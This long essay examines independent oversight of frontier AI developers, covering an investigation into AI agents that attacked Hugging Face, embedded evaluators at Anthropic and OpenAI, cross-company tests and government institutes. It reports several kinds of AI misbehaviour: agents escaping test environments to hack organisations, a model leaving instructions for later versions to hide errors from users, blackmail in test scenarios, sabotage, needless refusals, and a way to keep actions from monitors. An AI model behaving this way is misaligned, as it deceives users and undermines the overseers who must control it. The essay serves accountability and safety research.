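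OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it is more embarrassing than anything in the outside report. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board, although its own responders had found it a week earlier. An outsider would obviously want to ask why the information did not reach them, but the agreed questions did not cover this. They also did not cover OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that some of those safeguards would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had not tested this.

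### How accident investigation works in aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. Since 1975 it has been separate from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator. The regulator certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so its own mistakes may contribute to a crash. The president appoints the board's members, however, and in 2025 Donald Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown.

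METR is not a regulator and had no part in running OpenAI's test, but it had published its own pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before the attack. Anyone investigating whether earlier testing should have given more warning would have had to examine METR's work too.

The NTSB has only a few hundred employees and relies on what it calls the party system. It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline and the manufacturer, to supply experts who help gather facts under its direction. The parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB does the analysis and writes the report. It also restricts what the parties can tell the public. Boeing was a party to the investigation into why a panel blew out of a 737 in January 2024. After Boeing gave reporters unpublished information that June, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative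 material and barred it from questioning witnesses at a public hearing.

Critics have long worried that manufacturers use their place in NTSB investigations to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the NTSB is in charge. OpenAI's researchers gave METR much the same help that Boeing's engineers give the NTSB, explaining how the records came about and searching for more. But OpenAI also decided which dates to cover, which questions to leave out and what to redact.

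Unlike the NTSB, which can subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a court to enforce its demands, METR and Redwood could only request records. On August 3 they proposed a much broader set, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting the rest would take too long. It produced the larger set only after a draft report warned that the existing one contained a minority of the relevant activity. The prospect of that warning being published may have put some of the pressure on OpenAI that a subpoena would have, but it could not get METR and Redwood access to the excluded subjects.

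The NTSB normally publishes a docket for each major investigation, with factual reports, interview records and photographs, so that other experts can judge the evidence themselves. The law keeps some material out, including cockpit voice recordings. The Hugging Face investigation had no docket, so nobody else can reread the transcripts of those 100 agents and check whether the labels for their motives were right.

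Finally, the NTSB makes safety recommendations. It can't order anyone to adopt them, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Private companies have no such duty. METR and Redwood had no mandate to assess OpenAI's remedies, and OpenAI wrote its own plan of action, so the company had no outside recommendations to answer.

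In a major investigation, the NTSB usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to finish. METR and Redwood published four weeks after they reached their agreement with OpenAI. Their work most resembles a preliminary report, but no full investigation was due to follow.

### METR's proposal and Anthropic's incidents

METR had asked for much more. On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigating cases in which AI agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 such incidents at the major companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers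 leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

| What METR proposed | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
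| For the most thorough inquiries, retrain with some data removed | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the company's fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes METR's explicit statement that the OpenAI work was brief and did not search for root causes. Most of the missing items would explain why the agents behaved as they did. Without them, an investigator can describe this attack in detail but can't say whether the next model will do something similar.

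Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several of Anthropic's Claude models had also hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April 2026. One of the models tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. METR later took up these incidents too, but its list of publications in late November 2026 included no report on them. METR may still have published one, since the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

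### Investigators who need an invitation

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but denied that their report was independent "in any sense". The reader argued that OpenAI could redact their findings and, if it disliked the result, refuse to invite them or anyone else next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

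The reply is that nobody else had access. Another reader on the forum thought the investigation was limited but much better than OpenAI's account alone, and the record supports that view. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, and they published a different account of the agents' motives. They also say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The exclusions did more harm than the redactions because they kept the investigators from examining the company's own conduct.

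Two senators have since questioned OpenAI on their own initiative. According to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with a September deadline. Senators can press for answers about who knew what, but they have no team of specialists to review 1,300 transcripts.

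Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body with expertise and the power to compel documents and testimony. It could bring in outside specialists such as METR. The same three researchers might then do much the same work, but OpenAI could no longer choose which weeks they examined or stop them from asking about its safeguards.

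## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that people from outside organisations would examine their models and safety work from inside the companies. These embedded evaluators are supposed to have nearly the same access as the company's own staff. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to ask OpenAI for every batch of records, whereas an evaluator with a company laptop could search for such records directly, if the contract allows it.

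### Testing a model from outside

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models over the internet shortly before release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described these tests as a way to confirm or add evidence for its safety claims and to guard against blind spots. The evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements because the models were unreleased.

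METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed this pattern. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and OpenAI updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. In a note at the top of its published summary, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Lawyers may have to check a summary for trade secrets, but a veto for the communications team, whose job is to protect the company's reputation, is harder to justify. Readers of an approved summary can't tell what the company would have refused to approve.

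"Access" can mean several things in such a test. A taxonomy from January 2026 distinguishes what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. It combines the first two into three levels:

- Access level 1 is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send the model questions and read its answers.
- Access level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators can see or change some of what lies behind the answers.
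- Access level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can study the model's internal workings. This level probably allows the most accurate assessments, and it may suit models that are far more capable than their predecessors or whose release depends on the result.

METR had more than black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol because it could read the model's raw reasoning and use the version without guardrails, but it did not have white-box access. The taxonomy is meant for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and does not grade the evaluator's right to publish, the issue that later caused most of the trouble between evaluators and companies.

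Even white-box access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" of the later stages of training. These would cover saved copies of the model from different points, the tasks it practised on, the behaviour that earned it rewards, and the company's response to any warning signs. A final test might show that a model behaves well without revealing whether training had removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to hide it.

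Training records can also expose a misleading test score. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only its training data can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

METR had already tried working inside both companies for short periods. In a project published in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some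 technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

The pair gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on October 22. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

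### The pledges and the five conditions

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. He made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

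OpenAI soon added details. According to Reuters, the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their own findings, but should agree with it on the scope and access before testing starts. Audits normally fix the scope in advance, but employees do not work this way. A staff safety researcher who notices something odd in one training run can usually look at the next one.

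Evaluators and academics responded on September 18 with the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which the AI Evaluator Forum published. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, and more than 200 by mid-October. They set out five conditions:

1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on the findings.
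2. Different viewpoints. A company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a limited time.
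4. Protection from retaliation. The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. They have some protection from lawsuits, and funding that would continue after a harsh report.
5. Access. Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. The company may hold back sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

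The signatories want evaluators to examine training, safeguards, company practices and serious incidents as well as models. Some signatories run or work for organisations that do such evaluations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They therefore have an interest in gaining more access, but they also know from experience what companies tend to withhold.

None of the letter's five conditions prevents a company from choosing its own evaluators, a gap that the Gujarat experiment suggests is important. A company could satisfy all five and still pass over an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

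### Anthropic's first appointment

In September, Anthropic named a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture, as its planned first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Faculty was to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If Faculty wrote a damaging report, Accenture might lose much more than the evaluation fee, which is the same kind of conflict Enron's auditor had.

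Anthropic has a practical reason to pay evaluators, since few nonprofits can afford to keep a team inside an AI company for months. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). According to Clubic, Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the work.

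### The dispute over publication

Reuters found that the companies were asking for more control in private than they had suggested in public. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

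Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The July pilot was an exception, since METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

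The companies worried mainly that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is plausible. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

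Some trade secrets are also safety evidence. For example, knowing how much computing power a training run used is valuable to a competitor, and it also helps an evaluator judge how fast a company's models are improving. No redaction rule can fully protect that information and still let the public see it, so someone has to decide in each case whether secrecy or disclosure matters more. Under the agreements that followed, the company usually decides, but some evaluators can object in public.

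### The agreements

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

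METR's six evaluators are in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After that review, Anthropic said, it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Letting the company decide when to promote an evaluator gives a new one time to prove that it can keep secrets, but also a reason to avoid annoying the company in its first report.

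OpenAI took a different approach on November 16 and signed a separate agreement with each of four organisations for a defined piece of work. The main terms, which thezvi quotes at length, are:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope.
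- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would look at how the results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

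The table compares the two companies' terms. A dash marks a term that press accounts of the agreements do not give.

| | Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic, middle tier | Anthropic, highest tier | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | SecureBio | None named in October | METR (six people) | Apollo (six people), METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Systems open to view | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | More information than in the lowest tier | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each agreed question |
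| Contact with employees | — | — | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Payment from the company | — | — | None | METR: none. Others: — |
| Company approval to publish | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Apollo: not needed for conclusions, but there are limits on using what staff say |
| Redaction | Anthropic approves the report | Narrow categories | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
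| May say that something was withheld | — | Yes | Yes | Apollo: yes |

### How the agreements measure up

METR meets the letter's financial test of independence, since it takes no payment for its evaluations and has raised enough money elsewhere to keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR isn't independent of Anthropic because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic has ties. This objection is a fair reason to want other evaluators as well, but it would also apply to many of the people who know how to do this work.

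Accenture is not independent by the signatories' own wording, because it has other significant business with Anthropic. Goodfire is harder to classify. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it is not eager to please OpenAI. But thezvi thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and he is right that helping OpenAI's researchers correct a training run is different from checking their claims. Apollo's conflict-of-interest rules predate the agreement. They bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in Apollo's evaluation of it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

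Anthropic's evaluators have a wider range of expertise than OpenAI's, at least on paper. METR examines the risk of losing control of AI, SecureBio examines biological and chemical weapons, and Faculty examines the safeguards. OpenAI has signed up more organisations, but all four will work on how its models behave and whether its safeguards hold during training and internal use. None will examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The four organisations' tasks also overlap little, so they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

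On transparency, METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the letter. Anthropic cannot veto a report, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. In November, METR used this kind of freedom to warn readers about Anthropic's heavy redactions, but the warning did not let anyone else check METR's conclusions. SecureBio cannot publish without Anthropic's permission. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share publicly its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine.

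Protection from retaliation is the weakest part of both companies' arrangements. METR has its own money, but no press account of either set of agreements mentions protection from lawsuits or a guarantee that access will continue after a harsh report. A company that dislikes a four-month or six-week pilot can let the agreement end, so it doesn't need to retaliate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

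METR's access at Anthropic nearly satisfies the final condition, but it excludes model architecture, the design of the system. Under the letter, companies may withhold customers' data but not architecture. The exclusion could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because evaluators would then have less reason to trust the written reasoning they read. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal approval when the stakes justify it. OpenAI's agreements fall far short of the condition because each one limits the evaluator to selected material on an agreed subject.

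METR's team at Anthropic also works behind an information barrier, so other METR researchers cannot see its material, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else. This reduces the risk of a leak to OpenAI, where METR will also be working, but it makes it harder for METR to compare the two companies, which it did in its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year.

### Apollo's assessment of OpenAI

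Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of OpenAI's four. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls that are supposed to keep it, or its successors, in line:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
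4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

One report will cover the first claim, and a second will cover the other three. Each will describe Apollo's methods and conclusions and list the questions Apollo could not assess.

Apollo can check the claim about training by examining relevant code and data, saved copies of the model from earlier in training, and reinforcement learning records that include the model's rewards and any available reasoning. It might look for cases where a model earned a high score after deceiving whatever was checking its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Apollo could start with this case and ask whether training had rewarded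 the behaviour and whether OpenAI's response had removed the cause.

Evaluation awareness, which Apollo and OpenAI have studied together, complicates the second claim. Records of real use inside the company help because the model then has less reason to think it is being tested.

But if Apollo relies on records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, it will miss whatever the monitors missed. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood found a way to hide hundreds of actions, which is a reason to test the fourth claim hard. It would be sensible for Apollo to also search a random sample of unflagged records, much as the Hugging Face investigators sampled the agents' messages.

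OpenAI limits the inquiry to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions in the reports. The rule will be hard to enforce, since evidence of a badly designed training run could be both embarrassing and a trade secret. Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

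### The attestation rule

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that, for two weeks, one set of training tasks rewarded a model for concealing failed work. Apollo could look for those tasks in the training records and, if it found them, report them without OpenAI's attestation. If the tasks belonged to a run outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

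The rule has some merit, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and others can later hold the company to a formal statement. But a request for attestation could reveal to OpenAI what an employee had said, and with only a few authorised employees, managers might easily guess who had said it. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier in a dispute that involved sharing information with outside evaluators. Employees who remember this may decide to say nothing that isn't already in a document.

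Accountants and bank examiners also prefer documents to conversation, but they use interviews to learn which documents to ask for. Apollo can still interview authorised staff for this purpose. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), it must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI, which would then often know what Apollo was looking for before Apollo found it.

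### "Employee-like access"

Several safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell far short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers and previously OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

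Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, including by analysing the company's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. METR had also said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

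OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are assessing.

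Both sides are largely right about the facts. The access is deep by the standards of a year earlier, when evaluators mostly queried a model from outside, and Apollo will be able to study training in much the way it had argued for. But employees have more access, including to Slack. The most useful evidence about the July failure at OpenAI would have been messages between the staff who had found the agents' message board and those who later restarted the test. An evaluator confined to models and training data would learn little about decisions like that restart. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Transluce's planned work in 2027 would come closer.

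Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow" but thought the four projects reasonable if they led to broader ones. Apollo likewise describes its pilot as a first step. The pledge went further than that, but OpenAI has set no date for the next step in most of these agreements.

### Whether six people are enough

A small team may be unable to make full use of even full access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports and test results, while large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He still prefers six evaluators to none, and thinks Anthropic should add more as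 its models become more capable.

Krell is right that METR cannot audit everything at Anthropic, but small teams can find serious faults. One person found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and two people found more at OpenAI in the same time. AI agents can also help with the reading if people check their work more closely than the Hugging Face investigators had time to.

A small team can't easily show that a fault is absent. If Apollo finds one clear case of a model sabotaging its own monitoring, it will have refuted the claim that this never happened in internal use. But if six people look for four months and find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how much they examined and how likely they were to notice a well-hidden case. All four claims Apollo is assessing are reassuring, so a favourable report should include the share of relevant runs and records the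 team searched and how often its methods catch subversion planted as a test.

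## Tests by rival companies and government institutes

Rival companies and government institutes can test an AI company's models without taking its money, but they need its cooperation to test a model before release or with the safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and British and American government institutes have tested models from both companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

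In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models that the other had already released. They shared their results with each other to avoid misunderstandings before publishing them on August 27. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the results don't describe their current ones, but the exercise is still the main evidence of how rivals behave when they test each other's models.

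Each company loosened some of the filters outside its models that block harmful requests, so the testers were studying the models themselves rather than products such as ChatGPT. They used the same interface as outside software developers, and Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They ran the same tests on Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also scored them, usually without knowing which model it was scoring. The results included:

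- Help with harm. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful projects, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough.
- Blackmail. In a fictional scenario built to tempt models into blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%.
- Needless refusals. In a set of extreme scenarios, o3 clearly refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

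On most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round their safeguards), invented facts, or schemed. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they couldn't look anything up. OpenAI's o3 declined far fewer. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more facts.

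To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on 13 scenarios and ran each one 100 times. In one, an agent promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and later has a strong reason to break the promise. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though it had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models.

Both companies admitted errors that affected the other's models. Bowman and colleagues used software built for Claude, which made OpenAI's models call tools in an unfamiliar way. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all conversations. Such a handicap can make a model look safer than it is. In a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their set-up, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning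 between steps.

In a jailbreak test comparing Claude with OpenAI's reasoning models, OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked safe answers as failures, and did so more often with Claude. In one such answer, Claude Opus 4 had advised a prejudiced landlord to use only lawful criteria for choosing tenants. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the models.

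Neither company disputed the other's main findings, and each reported improvements in a newer model based on its own assessment. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5, which it had launched that month, was much better. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on flattery in Claude Opus 4.1.

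The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping the data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a podcast's account that they had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The headline of Rai's source, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, is in the past tense, which fits Ehsan's version better.

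Even a signed agreement on those terms would have covered only models on sale, which would have excluded the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### How far to trust a rival

A rival developer knows how these models go wrong, has the computing power to test them and has its own unpublished tests. OpenAI said it valued Anthropic's tests of behaviour outside its usual priorities, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders.

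A rival could also win customers by making a competitor look dangerous. There was little sign of this in 2025, when Anthropic praised o3 and OpenAI corrected its grader's results in Claude's favour. But two companies that test each other also have a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may provoke another. OpenAI and Anthropic also share political interests. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, reported that the two were lobbying for planned federal rules on frontier models to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI too. Ehsan warns that dominant companies could end up certifying each other and raising the cost of entry for everyone else, without making models much safer.

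One polite exchange of tests can't show whether rivals will be fair when more is at stake. An outside body could help by pairing several developers at random, so that a company rarely tests its own tester. This would reduce the fear of direct retaliation, but companies would still be tempted to disparage their competitors.

Elon Musk, whose company develops AI models, has argued that a developer would face enormous legal liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. If he is right, a rival's warning would constrain a developer more than METR's reviews constrained Anthropic, which was free to ignore them. But Ehsan points out that a company can avoid a record of such warnings by refusing to take part in the testing. Companies that expect bad results may therefore be the least willing to volunteer for testing by rivals.

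### What the British and American institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes and renamed them in 2025.

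Neither institute had legal powers over AI companies when it was founded. Developers provided models voluntarily, usually under written agreements, and neither institute could block a release when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers over developers. The institutes are publicly funded, so they do not rely on the companies for money, and they choose their own tests. But the company decides which version of a model they get and how long they have to test it before release.

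UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the change of name, sets out three levels of testing:

1. Automated tests cover many subjects within a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. They may miss what a model can do when someone works harder to draw it out.
2. If those results are worrying, staff spend one to two weeks devising new attacks and examining individual successes and failures.
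3. For a large jump in ability, experts try to defeat the safeguards, and researchers may run trials of how much the model helps people with a task. This can take several weeks.

A company that offers a few days of access therefore limits the institute mostly to the first level. Unlike a private evaluator, the institute can design tests using government expertise and secret information about hackers or weapons. But UK AISI thought the science was "too nascent" to certify that a model was safe. It also described itself as a "constructive partner" that helped developers improve their safeguards as well as checking their claims.

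Both institutes publish findings on some of the models they test, and AISI releases its testing software for free. In late 2024 they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published their reports only afterward. The developers could act on the findings before release, but nobody else could use them to argue for a delay.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to the newsletter Transformer's critical account of the release, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI nevertheless released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests from everyone except vetted users.

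OpenAI and AISI gave different accounts of those safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that outside testers working in its own campaigns had confirmed this. In their tests, the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. AISI had been unable to properly check whether that version worked.

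Both accounts can be true because they concern different versions of the safeguards. OpenAI's evidence is also limited, since blocking every known jailbreak doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. AISI could have measured that by trying again to find one.

If the repair had achieved nothing and AISI's experts could still find a new jailbreak every six hours on average, at random times, a 24-hour attempt would fail only about 2% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because the six-hour average comes from a single success, but they suggest that even a short retest would have been useful.

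Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may have worked and that OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious ones. But it objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and argues that no developer should make the final decision on such a release. Giving that decision to AISI would be difficult if the institute still believes that it can't certify a model as safe. AISI could instead have the narrower power to hold a release for a fixed number of days while it tests the final version, without having to declare the model safe.

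### Joint tests and what evaluators should disclose

If governments rely on an institute's results, someone should check the institute too, and other countries' institutes are obvious candidates. AISI and CAISI belong to the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international network founded under a different name in November 2024. Its other members include Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the European Union.

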